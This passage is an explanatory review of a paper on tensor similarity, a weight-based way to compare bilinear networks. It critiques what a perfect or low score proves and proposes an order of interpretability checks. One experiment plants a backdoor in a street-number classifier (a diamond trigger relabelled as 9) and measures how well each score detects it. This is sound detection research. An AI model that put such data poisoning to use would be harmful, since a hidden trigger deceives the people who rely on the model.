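Every test so far depends on the chosen inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence by comparing weights, for a class of networks whose weights directly determine a polynomial.

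The basic component is a bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of linear functions of the input and adds up the products:

yₖ = Σ over h of Dₖₕ (Lₕ·x)(Mₕ·x).

Multiplying out the weights in D, L and M gives a tensor, a table with one entry for each combination of an output and a pair of inputs. Attention can take a similar form if the product of two linear attention patterns replaces the usual softmax.

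For a single layer, tensor similarity is equivalent to a cosine between the two networks' outputs, averaged over all inputs from a standard normal distribution:

sim = E[y(x)·y′(x)] / √( E[‖y(x)‖²] · E[‖y′(x)‖²] ).

The average can be computed exactly from the weights, without sampling inputs. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input.

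The score stays the same under weight changes that don't affect the function, such as reordering the hidden units, exchanging L and M, or doubling one and halving the other. For example, a layer with one hidden unit can compute (x+y)(x−y), and a layer with two can compute the same function as x² − y². Their raw tensors have a cosine of 0.71. Averaging the entries for xy and yx, which always multiply the same quantity, makes the tensors identical and the score 1.

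Most of the experiments follow a single network through training. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer image classifier on street numbers, then inserted a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them all as 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. To measure how sharply each score separated the versions before and after the change, they subtracted the average similarity between the two periods from the average similarity within them.

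| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images to detect a change in how the network recognises a 9, but it doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like.

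In another experiment, a one-layer network learned addition modulo 113. It first memorised the training examples and only later answered new ones correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The scores between saved versions fell into three blocks, for the initial, memorising and final networks, and the network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples had jumped. The largest test used a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and 101 saved versions. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

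The main limitation is that the algebra doesn't work for softmax attention, normalisation or non-polynomial activation functions. GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and nearly all other language models in use contain these, so the method can't yet be applied to them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point to evidence that networks built from bilinear parts can perform comparably.

### Whether the same function means the same mechanism

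For a single layer, a perfect score verifies that the two functions are proportional, which is a weaker claim than the "identical internal logic" Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as verifying. The layer that computes x² − y² and the layer that computes (x+y)(x−y) agree on every input, but only the first has a unit holding x², which a researcher can patch from another input. The two therefore have different mechanisms under whole-unit alignments.

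For deeper networks, averaging over every reordering of the inputs would take too much computation, so the method averages within each layer instead. Suppose one two-layer network computes x² and y² and multiplies them, while another computes xy and squares it. Both compute x²y², but the method gives them a score of 0, because xy doesn't overlap with x² or y² in the first layer. A score of 1 still guarantees that two networks compute proportional functions, but a lower score doesn't guarantee that they compute different ones, contrary to the paper's central claim. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't discuss this case, which follows from the algorithm in their appendix.

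This behaviour is a side effect of the approximation, and nobody has checked which differences in mechanism it detects. Someone interested in mechanisms might still prefer it, since the two networks do take different steps.

Two networks can also share a mechanism on one task without being equal on all inputs. Two language models that identify indirect objects in the same way but differ in everything else would have low tensor similarity. The paper shows this effect in a small experiment. Tensor similarity correlated at above 0.9 with the similarity of outputs for eight of nine input distributions, but at only 0.61 for the ninth, in which one input was always −10 and many of the weights made no difference to the answer.

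### Which check to add first

Ablating the matching directions takes the least work of any check, and it should come first because the others are pointless if the networks don't use those directions. Finding the directions requires only activations and derivatives. In the smallest GPT-2, 64 prompts were enough to find the agreement direction, although the two cores for indirect-object identification took 12,000 sentence pairs per model and a large GPU. Testing an unrelated task at the same time adds very little work.

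The next step is to swap all the relevant information. This requires training a rotation for each model, which takes about as much work as training a stitch but gives the assessor more information. It would have shown that the match between the recurrent networks and the transformers was false.

The most informative check for a standard transformer is to swap one intermediate variable. It also takes the most effort, since someone has to propose an algorithm and work out what each swap should do. Comparing networks without interpreting them was attractive because it avoided that effort. This check brings some of it back, so it makes sense to run it only on pairs that have passed the easier tests.

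| Order | Check | Main cost | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep, remove and reverse the matching directions in both models | Activations and derivatives on the task | The match is in structure that the networks don't use |
| 2 | Repeat the removal on an unrelated task | A second set of prompts | The directions are needed for everything, so removing them says little about this task |
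| 3 | Swap all task-relevant information in both directions | One trained rotation per model | The activations correlate, but the networks use them differently |
| 4 | Swap one intermediate variable, with restricted alignments | A proposed algorithm and the expected result of each swap | The networks reach the same answer by different steps |
| 5 | Compute tensor similarity, if both networks are built from bilinear parts | Little computation, but an unusual architecture | The networks agree on the test inputs and differ elsewhere |

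For standard transformers, the closest substitute for the last check is to repeat the other checks on new templates and names. If the networks still match, a hidden difference is less likely but still possible.
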